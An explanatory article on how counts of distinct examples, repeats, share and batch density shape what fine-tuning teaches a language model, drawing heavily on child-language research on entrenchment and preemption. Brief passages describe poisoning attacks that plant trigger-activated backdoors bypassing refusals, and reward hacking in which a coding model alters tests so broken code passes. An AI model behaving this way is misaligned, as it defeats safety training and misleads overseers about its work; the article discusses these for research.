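# How Frequency and Repetition in Training Data Decide Which Behaviours Fine-Tuning Fixes in a Language Model

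## What is being counted when a model learns from examples?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, and to give that assistant habits that matter for safety, such as declining to help with a weapon. It can also give a model bad habits, by accident or because an outsider has tampered with the examples. People want to know how many examples it takes for a model to learn a habit, good or bad. This is hard to answer because "a hundred examples" can mean a hundred copies of one example or a hundred different ones, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

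Linguists first encountered a version of this problem in studying how children learn language. Children learn not to say "she laughed me" even though adults rarely correct such mistakes, so they must learn it from the sentences they hear. Researchers still disagree about which of those sentences count and whether repeats count.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a very large function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.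 The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving.

Much of what a base model has picked up at this stage is plain frequency. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training with three simple measures: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its surroundings. Together these measures explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words. That figure is a reason to take counting seriously, though the remaining 2% may well hold much of what makes models useful.

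Fine-tuning uses the same training process on far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the kind that matters most here, each example pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which a stronger model had written. Developers also use reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own responses and a grader rewards or penalises them. It is less clear how to count examples there, because the model generates the training material as it goes.

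### What one step of training does

At each training step, the software takes a handful of examples, called a batch, and measures how badly the model predicts them. One complete pass through the training set is an epoch. In a worked example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a training set of 1,000 examples split into batches of 50 takes 20 steps per epoch.

The measure of "how badly" is the loss. For a response of several words, it is the sum of the surprisals of those words, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a word:

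loss = −log P(word 1 | prompt) − log P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) − …

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, take the logarithm to base 2, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word that the model was certain of has none. The software then computes the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

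new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the move.

Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a request, a refusal with probability 20% and compliance with probability 80%, and the training example shows the refusal. The model gives each reply a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. A training step changes each score in proportion to the gap between the probability the example calls for (100% for the refusal, 0% for compliance) and the model's current probability. With a learning rate of 0.1 applied directly to the scores, the refusal's score rises by 0.08 and the compliance score falls by 0.08, which raises the probability of refusal from 20% to 22.7%. If the model already refuses 90% of the time, the gap is only 0.1, and the same example raises the probability from 90% to 90.2%, an increase about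 one-fifteenth as large.

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so when the refusal becomes more likely, the other responses together become less likely by the same amount. Any one of those thousands of responses can still become more likely. Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the effect that a training step on one example has on another into three factors: the gap just described, the similarity between the two examples as measured by the model's gradients, and a correction that keeps the probabilities summing to one. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, one step on a picture of a 4 also raised the probability of the answer "4" for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, and had almost no effect for a picture of a 0.

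Language models behave in a related way. Ren fine-tuned several models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 5,000 prompts with one preferred response each, and tracked 500 of those prompts. The preferred response became more probable throughout training. Rephrasings of it also rose in probability at first, because they were similar to it, but fell later, once the gap between the model's prediction and the preferred response had shrunk and the upward pull had weakened. Scrambled, ungrammatical strings became less probable throughout. Preferred responses to other training prompts kept rising as well, although they did not answer the question. Ren hypothesizes that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model reuses a phrase that was right somewhere else.

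The number of examples is a poor measure of how much a model learns, because an example's effect depends on how much the model has left to learn from it and on what else the training set contains.

### Four quantities that share a name

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, and 500 of them show some pattern, such as refusing one kind of request. The developer trains for 10 epochs in batches of 32.

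The number of *distinct examples* is 500, counting each item that shows the pattern once. The nearest idea in linguistics is type frequency, the number of different words that occur in a construction. *Exposures* are the times the model trains on the pattern, including repeats, so there are 500 × 10 = 5,000. Linguists would compare this with token frequency. The pattern's *share* of the training set is 500 in 50,000, or 1%. The *expected number of examples per batch* is 1% of 32, or 0.32.

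That last number, a third of an example per batch, is an average. If the software shuffles the data at random, about 72% of batches contain no example of the pattern, and the other 28% contain one or occasionally more. Ten epochs take roughly 15,600 steps, and about 4,300 of those include an example of it.

The four come apart as soon as the developer changes anything:

| Change to the case | Distinct examples | Exposures | Share | Expected per batch |
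|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 5,000 | 1% | 0.32 |
| Add 50,000 unrelated examples | 500 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.16 |
| Train for one epoch only | 500 | 500 | 1% | 0.32 |
| Use 50 distinct examples, ten copies of each | 50 | 5,000 | 1% | 0.32 |
| Use batches of 320 | 500 | 5,000 | 1% | 3.2 |

An experimenter who reports that "1% of the data" was enough could be describing any of four of these five rows. The row with 50 distinct examples is the easiest to mistake for the original case, because three of its four numbers match, but the model has seen only a tenth as many distinct examples.

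The number of steps, or weight updates, also changes, though the table doesn't show it. With batches of 320, the exposures stay at 5,000 but there are about 1,500 updates instead of 4,300. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of training on worked reasoning, controls for this by fixing the total number of updates, which it calls the update budget. With one example per batch, that total is epochs times distinct examples, so a run with fewer examples and more epochs can have exactly as many updates as the run it is compared with.

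Work on data poisoning, where an attacker inserts training items to teach an unwanted behaviour, also needs to distinguish the density of poisoned examples within the batches that contain them from how often those batches occur. The same average per batch can describe a few poisoned examples in every batch or many in an occasional one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their main finding was that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the data, which they could not have seen by recording only percentages.

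### Which behaviours, and what counts as an example of one

A safety-relevant pattern is any regularity in a model's responses that affects how much harm the model can do. Refusing dangerous requests is the most familiar one that developers try to teach.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In one backdoor that Souly and colleagues built, the model refuses harmful requests but complies when the trigger follows the request. Ordinary safety testing can miss this because testers do not know the trigger.

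Reward hacking is a tendency to get a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. A coding model might alter the tests so that its broken program passes. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. For instance, a model trained on code with undisclosed security holes can start giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code.

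Examples of refusal are easy to count because the training data shows the same behaviour being tested. In emergent misalignment, the two differ. People worry about behaviour such as malicious advice, but a training set of six thousand distinct pieces of insecure code contains no examples of it. Anyone who reports how many examples it takes has to name both the pattern in the examples and the behaviour measured afterwards.

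### Four tests of whether a model has learned it

The obvious test is to give the model its training prompts again and see how often the behaviour appears. This is useful for tracking learning as it happens, and Ren did it with 500 of the 5,000 training prompts. But a model can do well on this test by memorising its examples. The test can also miss learning if the experimenter only samples responses. A response whose probability rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred is a hundred times more likely but will still rarely appear in a small sample, whereas measuring its surprisal would reveal the change.

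Whether the behaviour spreads to new prompts is a separate question, and usually the more important one for safety, because a model that refuses only the 500 requests in its training set isn't useful. When the behaviour is unwanted, wide spread is harmful, and emergent misalignment is an extreme case.

A learned behaviour can also depend on a trigger, which Souly and colleagues test with three measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts with a similar but different phrase. A backdoor that scores high on all three is both effective and precise. These measures should also be used outside research on attacks, because ordinary fine-tuning can create triggers that nobody chose. If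 a model refuses only when a request has the wording typical of the training set, a user can avoid the refusal by rephrasing.

The final test is persistence, which is whether the behaviour survives later training that does not support it. A behaviour can pass the other tests and still fail this one. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and all three of the mixtures of poisoned and clean batches they tried reached an attack success rate near 100%. When they continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoors weakened at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but had a higher success rate after 3,000 steps, which led the researchers to doubt that a single number can describe persistence. Three mixtures are too few to identify the cause of the difference, but they do show that counting the examples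 needed to plant a behaviour does not measure how many are needed to make it last.

### Entrenchment, preemption and the everyday word

Research on children also offers two candidates for what a learner counts. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory*, a survey of the field, credits one to Braine and Brooks and the other to Goldberg. It presents both as ways that patterns of use could limit overgeneralisation, the extension of a pattern to cases where it does not belong.

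Entrenchment is the hypothesis that hearing a word often in any attested use makes its unattested uses less acceptable. A child often hears "the baby laughed" and "he laughed at me" but never "she laughed me", and eventually infers that, if people said such a thing, the child "would have heard it by now", as *The Retreat from Locative Overgeneralisation Errors* puts it. Statistical preemption is the narrower hypothesis that only a competing form with the same meaning has this effect. Hearing "she made me laugh" makes "she laughed me" less acceptable because people say the first where they could have said the second. Both hypotheses rely on indirect negative evidence, meaning that the child learns a form is wrong from what people say instead, without being corrected.

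Entrenchment and preemption differ in which uses of a verb count. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, searched 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers and found "laugh" used as a verb 1,781 times, including 99 times in the pattern "make someone laugh". All 1,781 uses count towards entrenchment, but only those 99 count towards preemption. Because the 1,781 uses include the 99, the two explanations are hard to tell apart, and researchers have argued over them for about forty years.

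Entrenchment, in the linguists' sense, concerns forms that the learner has never met. The everyday sense, "hard to get rid of", describes persistence instead, which concerns what later training does to a behaviour the model already has. A model could show either without the other. For example, long practice at refusing in one set phrase might make every other way of refusing less probable, yet a short course of fine-tuning on something else might still remove the whole habit.

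## How do children learn what not to say?

Young English-speaking children sometimes use sentences that adults do not. One three-year-old protested "Don't giggle me". Another child, aged two years and eight months, turned down more grapes because "they just cough me", and an eight-year-old asked "Do you think it'll fix?" *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues, 2015) lists these among the errors researchers have recorded. Children eventually stop making such errors, but it is hard to explain how.

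Children make these errors by extending patterns they have heard to new verbs, a habit that is often useful. A child who has heard both "the ball rolled" and "the man rolled the ball" can hear "the vase broke" and say "Daddy broke the vase", which is good English though she may never have heard it. The same step leads from "the baby giggled" to the error "Daddy giggled the baby".

### Baker's paradox

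The linguist C. L. Baker pointed out in 1979 that children have to learn the limits of such patterns from correct sentences alone. A child who assumed that every sentence she had not heard was wrong could never say anything new, but if she assumed they were all acceptable, she would still use "giggle" to mean "make someone giggle" as an adult. Yang's (2015) *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence* illustrates this problem with the verb "donate". Children hear many verbs that work two ways, as in "tell Bill the story" and "tell the story to Bill". People say "donate the painting to the museum" but not "donate the museum the painting", and no sentence the child hears rules out the second form.

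Regular correction would solve the problem, but parents care more about what a child means than how she says it. Boyd and Goldberg (2011) observe in *Learning What NOT to Say* that a mother who hears "Me loves you, Mommy" will probably respond with a hug. Parents do sometimes repeat a child's sentence in a better form. Chouinard and Clark (2003) found that adults did so after up to two-thirds of the errors that five two-year-olds made. Boyd and Goldberg doubt that this is typical, since most of the parents had been to college and were being recorded.

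Even frequent correction could not fully explain how children learn what not to say, because it comes only after a mistake. Ambridge (2012) points to experiments in which children and adults rejected "The funny clown meeked Bart". Nobody could have corrected them for saying this before, because "meek" was an invented verb for a kind of laughing.

The invented verb also shows that children pay attention to meaning, since they had no history of its use to rely on. The psychologist Steven Pinker proposed that children sort verbs into classes by meaning and learn which classes fit which constructions, or sentence patterns. Boyd and Goldberg accept that a verb has to fit but point out that fit cannot explain everything. "She told him the news" is fine and "She explained him the news" is odd, though the two verbs mean much the same. The frequency hypotheses, entrenchment and preemption, are attempts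 to explain cases like this.

### What a child might be counting

Entrenchment, which Braine and Brooks proposed in 1995, is the idea that each time children hear a verb, they become less likely to accept it in constructions where they have never heard it. This doesn't require the child to reason. Ambridge and colleagues note that in a simple neural network, strengthening the links between "laugh" and the constructions it occurs in necessarily weakens its links to other constructions.

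Stefanowitsch suggested a version in 2008 that puts a number on the absence. Boyd and Goldberg go through his calculation for the verb "say" and the construction in "Dad told Sue something nice". His corpus (a searchable collection of texts) contains 136,551 verbs, of which 3,333 are "say", and the construction occurs 1,824 times. If "say" took this construction as often as verbs in general do, the corpus should contain

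1,824 × 3,333 / 136,551 ≈ 44.5

examples of it. There are none, and a learner who expected about 44 has good reason to conclude that "Dad said Sue something nice" is wrong.

Preemption depends on a different number. Goldberg (2011), in *Corpus evidence of the viability of statistical preemption*, defines it as a conditional probability. For a given verb, construction B preempts construction A if this probability is high:

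P(speakers use B | the situation would suit A)

For "she laughed me", B is "she made me laugh", and the situations that count are those where one person makes another laugh. A single use of B is not enough, because it could be a slip or reflect a subtle difference in meaning.

The hypotheses disagree about which errors should sound worst. The corpus of family conversation in which Wang and colleagues counted "laugh" shows this well, because some verbs are common overall but rare in the competing construction:

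| Verb | All uses | Uses like "make someone laugh" |
|---|---|---|
| sleep | 8,614 | 33 |
| cry | 6,166 | 49 |
| laugh | 1,781 | 99 |
| smile | 724 | 15 |
| sneeze | 461 | 31 |

If entrenchment is right, and nothing else differs between the verbs, "she slept me" should sound worse than "she laughed me", because children hear "sleep" almost five times as often as "laugh". If preemption is right, the opposite should be true, because children hear "make someone laugh" three times as often as "make someone sleep".

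Both hypotheses have trouble with some sentences. Boyd and Goldberg object that entrenchment rules out too much, since people say "The python coughed her back out" and "snoring his head off", even though both verbs are common in ordinary uses and very rare in these constructions. Preemption allows these sentences because the ordinary use, such as "the python coughed", does not mean the same thing.

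Children may not hear enough of the competing forms for preemption to work. Ambridge and colleagues found that constructions like "made the baby laugh" account for only 0.4% of uses in speech to children. For other errors, children seldom hear the competing form with the verb in question. For example, "An hour was lasted by the film" is plainly wrong, but few toddlers hear "the film lasted an hour".

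### Experiments with puppets and invented words

Brooks, Tomasello and colleagues (1999), in *Young children's overgeneralizations with fixed transitivity verbs*, tested entrenchment on 72 children in three equal groups, aged three, four or five, and eight. The children watched puppets perform four actions. For each action, the experimenters chose two verbs of similar meaning, one more familiar to children than the other, such as "disappear" and "vanish". The experimenters then asked questions that invited the children to overgeneralise. At every age, children made more errors with the less familiar verbs. Theakston's 2004 study of how children and adults judge sentences also supported entrenchment.

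Pairing verbs of similar meaning makes it unlikely that meaning caused the difference. But it does not separate entrenchment from preemption, because a child who has heard "disappear" more often has probably also heard "made the rabbit disappear" more often.

Brooks and Tomasello (1999), in *How Children Constrain Their Argument Structure Constructions*, used invented verbs so that they could control everything the children had heard of them. They taught two verbs to each of 96 children, 32 at each of three ages (two and a half, four and a half, and six to seven). All the children heard each verb in a basic construction, such as "Ernie's meeking the car". Half also heard an alternative, in this case a passive. When an experimenter asked what was happening with the car, these children could answer "It's getting meeked" instead of the overgeneralisation "It's meeking".

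Hearing the alternative reduced overgeneralisation only in children aged four and a half or older. Boyd and Goldberg report a test of another pair of constructions, in which some six- and seven-year-olds heard only "The cow is chamming" and others also heard "Ernie's making the cow cham". The second group was less than half as likely to say that Ernie "chammed the cow". Brooks and Zizak found preemption in children again in 2002.

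These results show that a competing form changes what children say. They are weaker evidence about which forms children consider wrong, because a child who answers "It's getting meeked" may just be using the phrase that comes to mind first.

Boyd and Goldberg studied the question in adults, using adjectives. English speakers say "the boy is asleep" but avoid "the asleep boy", and they treat "afraid", "alone" and "awake" the same way. Linguists call these a-adjectives. The experimenters invented a-adjectives such as "ablim" and ordinary-looking adjectives such as "chammy", and had people describe scenes with them.

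In the first experiment, people who had never met the new words already put "ablim" before a noun less often than "chammy". In the second, they first read or heard some of the new a-adjectives in relative clauses, as in "the pig that was ablim moved to the star", where "the ablim pig" would have been possible. Afterwards they avoided "the ablim pig" about as much as "the asleep boy". They also avoided putting other invented a-adjectives before a noun, though they had not met those in relative clauses, so they had generalised from a few examples to a whole class of words.

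The third experiment used sentences like "the hamster that's ablim and proud of himself moved to the star". The speaker has another reason to use a relative clause in these sentences, because "the proud of himself hamster" is impossible regardless of where "ablim" can appear. Participants discounted these sentences as evidence about "ablim". This is hard to reconcile with a learner that only counts how often a word occurs in each position, but it fits Goldberg's definition, under which a sentence counts as evidence only if the other form would have been suitable.

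Yang doubts that any of this helps a child, because real speech contains so little of the right evidence. In about 180,000 utterances addressed to children, he found 65 that used an adjective in a relative clause, covering 46 different adjectives. Eighteen of the 46 never appeared before a noun, so a child relying on preemption might conclude that they cannot. That conclusion would be right for only six of the 18 and wrong for the other 12, which include "careful" and "annoying". Preemption would also miss nine of the 12 a-adjectives in the corpus, because those nine never occurred in a relative clause.

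Most of the false alarms remained when Yang searched 4.3 million words, roughly a year of input for some children. Goldberg could reply that one relative clause is not enough to establish a high probability, so a child should draw no conclusion about "careful". But by that standard, the child has almost no evidence about "asleep" either. Yang's figures are a serious objection for a-adjectives and a weaker one for verbs like "laugh", where competing forms are easier to find.

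### Two counts that rise together

Most of the evidence from real verbs comes from asking people to rate errors and checking whether the ratings follow the verbs' frequencies in a corpus. This method is bad at distinguishing the hypotheses, because the counts they depend on overlap and verbs that are common in one construction tend to be common in the others.

Bidgood, Pine and colleagues (2021), in *Verb argument structure overgeneralisations for the English intransitive and transitive constructions*, tried to measure preemption and entrenchment separately. In a corpus of 100 million words of British English, they estimated that "laugh" occurs 31 times in the transitive construction, as in "she laughed me", 101 times in "make someone laugh", and 8,115 times in other ways. They compared the 31 with the 101 to score preemption, and the 31 with the 8,115 to score entrenchment. They left the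 101 out of the entrenchment score so that no sentence counted twice.

They compared each ratio with that of the other verbs in the study. The transitive is almost a thousand times as common as the construction with "make" for those verbs, but less than a third as common for "laugh". On a logarithmic scale where a negative score means that a verb favours the transitive less than the other verbs do, "laugh" scored −11.03 for preemption and −8.10 for entrenchment. Many other verbs also had strongly negative scores on both. Across the ratings, the correlation between the two scores was between 0.71 and 0.86, where 1 would mean that they carried the same information.

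Measures of preemption and entrenchment are strongly correlated, a problem statisticians call collinearity. To separate the effect of preemption from that of entrenchment, an analysis needs verbs that score high on one and low on the other. When there are few such verbs, a small error in a corpus count can determine which hypothesis appears better supported.

Ambridge and colleagues had 72 people in each of three age groups (five to six, nine to ten, and young adults) rate errors in nine constructions on a five-point scale. They tested each hypothesis separately to avoid collinearity between the predictors. A verb's overall frequency predicted the ratings of the two older groups, while the frequency of the competing construction did not predict any group's ratings. They concluded that the results supported entrenchment.

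In *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018) reanalysed that paper and four others with scores of the kind Bidgood and colleagues later used. With these better measures, preemption and entrenchment each almost always predicted the ratings when tested alone, but in studies of verb constructions the researchers could rarely separate the two effects. A meta-analysis of the studies found reliable effects of both, with some sign that preemption becomes stronger with age.

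Verbs such as "unsqueeze", a different kind of error, gave the clearest separation between entrenchment and the effect of a competing word. Entrenchment here depends on how often "squeeze" is used, while the competing word is something like "release", which has a different root. The two frequencies therefore need not rise together, and both effects appeared independently. This is the best evidence from natural language that entrenchment is real, although it concerns forming words rather than sentences.

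Bidgood and colleagues had 192 children and 24 adults rate sentences containing 120 more verbs. Each predictor, tested alone, predicted the ratings in every age group, but at most one of the two frequency measures did so when the predictors were analysed together. They also got 64 five- and six-year-olds to produce errors by having an experimenter describe one cartoon with a certain construction before the child described the next. Only preemption predicted any of these errors, and only those where an intransitive verb was used transitively, as in "The man laughed the girl". At least 20 of the children made the error every time they used a verb of the relevant kind, which made differences between verbs hard to detect.

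### Languages made for the purpose

Perek and Goldberg (2017) taught people an invented language, which let them control exactly which forms competed. It had six new verbs and two new constructions with different meanings. When one verb appeared in only one construction, even for events that suited the other, participants became reluctant to use that verb in the other construction. They also became more conservative with the other five verbs, but were still willing to use additional new verbs in whichever construction fitted the meaning.

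*Language learners' unacceptability judgments improve with repeated exposure to acceptable sentences* (Tachihara and Goldberg, 2022) reports a similar test on a real language, with 61 university students of Spanish. The test covered four points on which learners often go wrong, such as the choice between two verbs for "to be". On each of three days, the students read eight correct sentences covering two of the four points. They received no corrections and saw no incorrect sentences during those days. Two groups read sentences covering different points, so each could serve as a comparison for the other.

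Afterwards the students rated incorrect sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings were 3.88 points lower for the grammar they had read about than for the rest. Almost all the change came from intermediate students, whose ratings were 6.25 points lower, while beginners and advanced students showed no clear effect. Tachihara and Goldberg had predicted this before collecting the data. They reasoned that a beginner does not think of the wrong form strongly enough for the right one to compete with it, and that an advanced student already knows the form is wrong. The full account, *Learning Unacceptability* (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

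The four-point effect is small, but participants read only 24 sentences. Only 73 of the 128 students recruited finished the study, which is a reason for some caution. The study also had no group that read the same words in non-competing constructions, so it shows that correct sentences can teach people what is incorrect, but not that only preemption can do this.

Samara and colleagues (2025), in *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment*, tested the two kinds of evidence separately. In five experiments, adults and children heard invented words combined with invented particles (small words or endings), and later rated a combination they had never heard. To test preemption, some learners heard the word with a different particle that expressed the same meaning as the unheard combination. To test entrenchment, others heard the word only in combinations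 with other meanings. All learners rated the unheard combination both for words from training and for words that were new at the test. If training had taught a restriction, the familiar words should get lower ratings than the new ones.

The effect appeared in the preemption groups in all five experiments, but not in the entrenchment groups in any of them. For the entrenchment groups, the data favoured no effect in three experiments and were inconclusive in the other two.

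This is the strongest evidence in the dispute because the design removes the collinearity that undermined the earlier studies. It makes preemption the better-supported hypothesis but does not fully rule out entrenchment, because a few sessions with an invented word are very different from years of hearing "disappear", and the effect on words like "unsqueeze" still needs an explanation. Researchers can also control the evidence by training a language model on an edited corpus, which they could not do with a child.

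### Learning from what is missing

Probability theory can be used to calculate how strongly a missing form should count as evidence that it isn't allowed. Suppose a child is working out whether a verb allows only form B or both A and B, and expects A in 10% of uses if both are allowed. The probability that n uses are all B is 0.9ⁿ if both forms are allowed, and 1 if only B is. After 22 such uses the ratio is about ten to one in favour of "only B", and after 44 it is about a hundred to one.

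This is Bayesian inference, in which a learner moves her belief towards whichever hypothesis made the evidence more probable. The number of examples she needs depends on how often the missing form should have turned up. She needs about 230 uses to reach odds of ten to one if she expects A in 1% of them, but only four if she expects it in half.

The same arithmetic distinguishes entrenchment from preemption. When a baby laughs by itself, a speaker says "the baby laughed" whether or not English allows "she laughed the baby", so the sentence gives an ideal learner no information about whether that form is allowed. When someone makes the baby laugh, the speaker could say "she laughed the baby" if English allowed it, so each "made the baby laugh" is evidence that it doesn't. A learner who can tell these occasions apart will learn by preemption, while one who can't will have to treat every use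 of "laugh" as weak evidence, and her behaviour will look like entrenchment.

A child also has to get the expected 10% from somewhere. Perfors and colleagues answer this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* connects with entrenchment. The model learns about individual verbs and about verbs in general at the same time. In a simplified form, with two constructions, its prediction for a verb is

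P(next use is A) = (k + s × m) / (n + s)

where n is the number of times the learner has heard the verb, k is how many of those uses were A, and m is the average share of A across verbs. The number s measures how alike verbs are. It is large if most verbs mix A and B in similar proportions, and small if most verbs stick to one or the other.

Suppose m is 50% and a learner hears a new verb once, in form B. If s is 20, she now puts the chance of A on the next use at 10/21, or 48%, so one example has hardly changed her mind. If s is 0.2, she puts it at 0.1/1.2, or 8%. A learner with an s of 20 would need to hear the verb a hundred times, always in B, to become as confident as a learner with an s of 0.2 is after hearing it once. What a learner already knows about other verbs can therefore matter far more than how many times she hears this one.

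Yang objects that a child would have to compare everything each hypothesis allows with what she has heard, which may be impossible to compute in general. The best-known models of this type also go over the whole corpus repeatedly to find the best hypothesis, and their makers do not offer them as descriptions of how a mind works. This is a fair objection to treating the model as psychology, but a sensible learner's need for examples still depends on her expectations.

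### How many exceptions a rule can survive

Yang's own account does without missing sentences. He first proposed it in 2005, and linguists know it as the Tolerance Principle. If a rule could apply to N words that a child knows, she will treat it as general as long as the number of exceptions is no greater than

N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. A rule over 100 words can survive about 22 exceptions, and a rule over 1,000 words about 145.

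The formula comes from a claim about speed. Suppose the mind stores exceptions in a list, most frequent first, and has to go through the whole list before it applies the rule. The alternative is to have no rule and keep all the words in one list. Suppose also that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on.

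Finding a word in a single list of 100 words takes 19.3 steps on average. With a rule and 22 exceptions, a word that follows the rule takes 22 steps, because the search checks every exception first, while an exception takes about 6. If exceptions make up 22% of uses, the average is 18.5 steps, so the rule saves time. With 24 exceptions the average rises to 19.8, which is slower than the single list. The two averages are equal when the number of exceptions is approximately N/ln N, where N is the number of words.

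A child using this principle learns what not to say by not forming a rule. If she has heard enough of the relevant verbs in a construction, she extends it to the rest. Otherwise she uses it only with the verbs she has heard in it, so she needs no evidence against "donate the museum the painting". The principle could also explain why errors come and go. A rule that covers ten words can have four exceptions, or 40%, but one that covers 100 words can have only about 22%. A child with a small vocabulary may therefore form a rule that she has to give up as she learns more words, even if the proportion of exceptions stays the same.

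Yang proposes that children learn the limits on a-adjectives, such as "awake", by noticing which other words these adjectives resemble. People say "wide awake" and "well aware", much as they say "right here" and "right in the penalty box", but they do not use "right" this way with typical adjectives, as in "the car is right new". A child who groups "awake" with "here" can infer that "awake" does not go before a noun, because she already knows that nobody says "the here delivery".

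*A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence*, a reply to Yang, defends the role of preemption. "Afraid" is an awkward case for Yang's account because speakers avoid putting it before a noun, even though it was never a prepositional phrase. A broader problem is that the Tolerance Principle gives a yes-or-no answer, while people find some errors much worse than others. Boyd and Goldberg treat unacceptability as a matter of degree for this reason, and Bidgood and colleagues think any sharp line between verbs that allow a construction and verbs that do not is arbitrary. The principle's derivation also assumes that the mind searches a list one item at a time, and the threshold would change if the mind searched differently.

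### Variety and repetition in what children hear

Under the Tolerance Principle, only the number of distinct words matters, so hearing "give" a thousand times in a construction has the same effect as hearing it once. With entrenchment, every repetition matters. The experiments suggest that variety and repetition affect different things.

Repetition seems to matter for each individual word. Brooks and colleagues tested children on pairs of verbs with nearly the same meaning, and the children made fewer errors with the more familiar verb in each pair. If only the number of distinct words mattered, there should have been no difference. Tachihara and Goldberg found in earlier work that reading one correct sentence just before the test did not help language learners, but three days of reading did. They suspect that sleep may have helped, but their design cannot separate its effect from that of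 repetition.

Whether people extend a verb to a new construction depends partly on whether they have seen other verbs extended, Perek and Goldberg note, as Wonnacott and colleagues found with adults in 2008. The formula with s predicts this, since verbs that mix constructions make s large. It also predicts that people who see restricted verbs will be more cautious about extending others. Perek and Goldberg's participants seem to have done this, since one restricted verb out of six was enough to make them more careful with the rest.

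It is harder to say how much a child gains from hearing the same sentence again rather than a new one of the same kind. Ordinary speech rarely allows a clean comparison, because frequent verbs also occur in more varied sentences. The students in Tachihara and Goldberg's study read 24 different sentences once each, so "repeated exposure" there means repetition of a construction. Their result doesn't show whether reading one sentence 24 times would have worked as well.

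## Do language models learn what not to say in the same way?

Researchers can delete every "make someone laugh" from a language model's training text and check whether "she laughed me" becomes more likely. In 2026, three groups used models to test preemption and reached different conclusions. Guo and colleagues concluded in May that models learn restrictions on verbs by preemption. In June, Bonial, Post and colleagues concluded in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* that models do not preempt when the words are new. In September, Wang and colleagues reported that, for a single verb, training on the competing form makes the error more likely, the opposite of what preemption predicts.

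The groups used different models and different sentences, but much of the disagreement comes from what they chose to measure.

### A score for preemption

Guo and colleagues started with 14 base models that others had trained, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. They tested 120 verbs. Eighty were verbs of giving and telling, such as "donate", which takes only the form with "to". Another 20 were verbs like "laugh" and "melt", and the last 20 were like "pour", which takes "poured water into the glass" but not "poured the glass with water".

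For each verb, they called the more frequent of the two forms conventional and the other unconventional. The verb's preemption score is

(conventional uses + 1) / (conventional uses + unconventional uses + 2)

A verb with 80 conventional uses and no unconventional ones scores 81/82, or 0.99. A verb with 40 of each scores 0.5. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps verbs with few uses from getting extreme scores. The rival entrenchment score is the logarithm of the verb's total frequency.

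They compared these scores with a surprisal gap, which is the average surprisal per word of the unconventional sentence minus that of the conventional one, over five pairs of sentences. In the language model LLaMA-2 7B, the gap was 2.41 bits for verbs like "donate" that strongly prefer one form and 0.33 bits for verbs like "give" that take both. Across the 80 verbs of giving and telling, the gaps correlated well with people's preferences (0.79).

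To separate the two hypotheses, the researchers used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related when a third is held constant. The partial correlation with the gap was 0.72 for preemption, holding entrenchment constant, and 0.24 for entrenchment, holding preemption constant. Because a model's probabilities reflect the same kind of text as the scores, the researchers also compared the scores with people's judgments, without using the models. This comparison gave 0.58 for preemption and 0.12 for entrenchment.

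These numbers are good evidence that models learn which form each verb usually takes, but weaker evidence about how they learn it, because the preemption score also falls whenever the unconventional form occurs. "Give" has a low score because people say "give the library the books", and the models have trained on such sentences. A learner that copied the frequency of each form, with no competition between them, would produce much the same pattern.

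Preemption and entrenchment make different predictions about verbs that never occur in the unconventional form, but the score barely distinguishes between these verbs. Eight conventional uses give a score of 0.90, 80 give 0.99 and 800 give 0.999. When the researchers replaced the score with a plain count of conventional uses, the variance explained fell from 68% to 41%. This suggests that much of the score's success comes from the rarity of the unconventional form.

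Goldberg's definition of preemption also counts only the occasions when the other form would have been suitable, whereas this score counts every use. Guo and colleagues accept that the score is a proxy. For verbs like "laugh", their parsing rules appear to compare "laughed the baby" with "the baby laughed" and to put "made the baby laugh" in a separate class, although "made the baby laugh" should be the form that preempts "laughed the baby".

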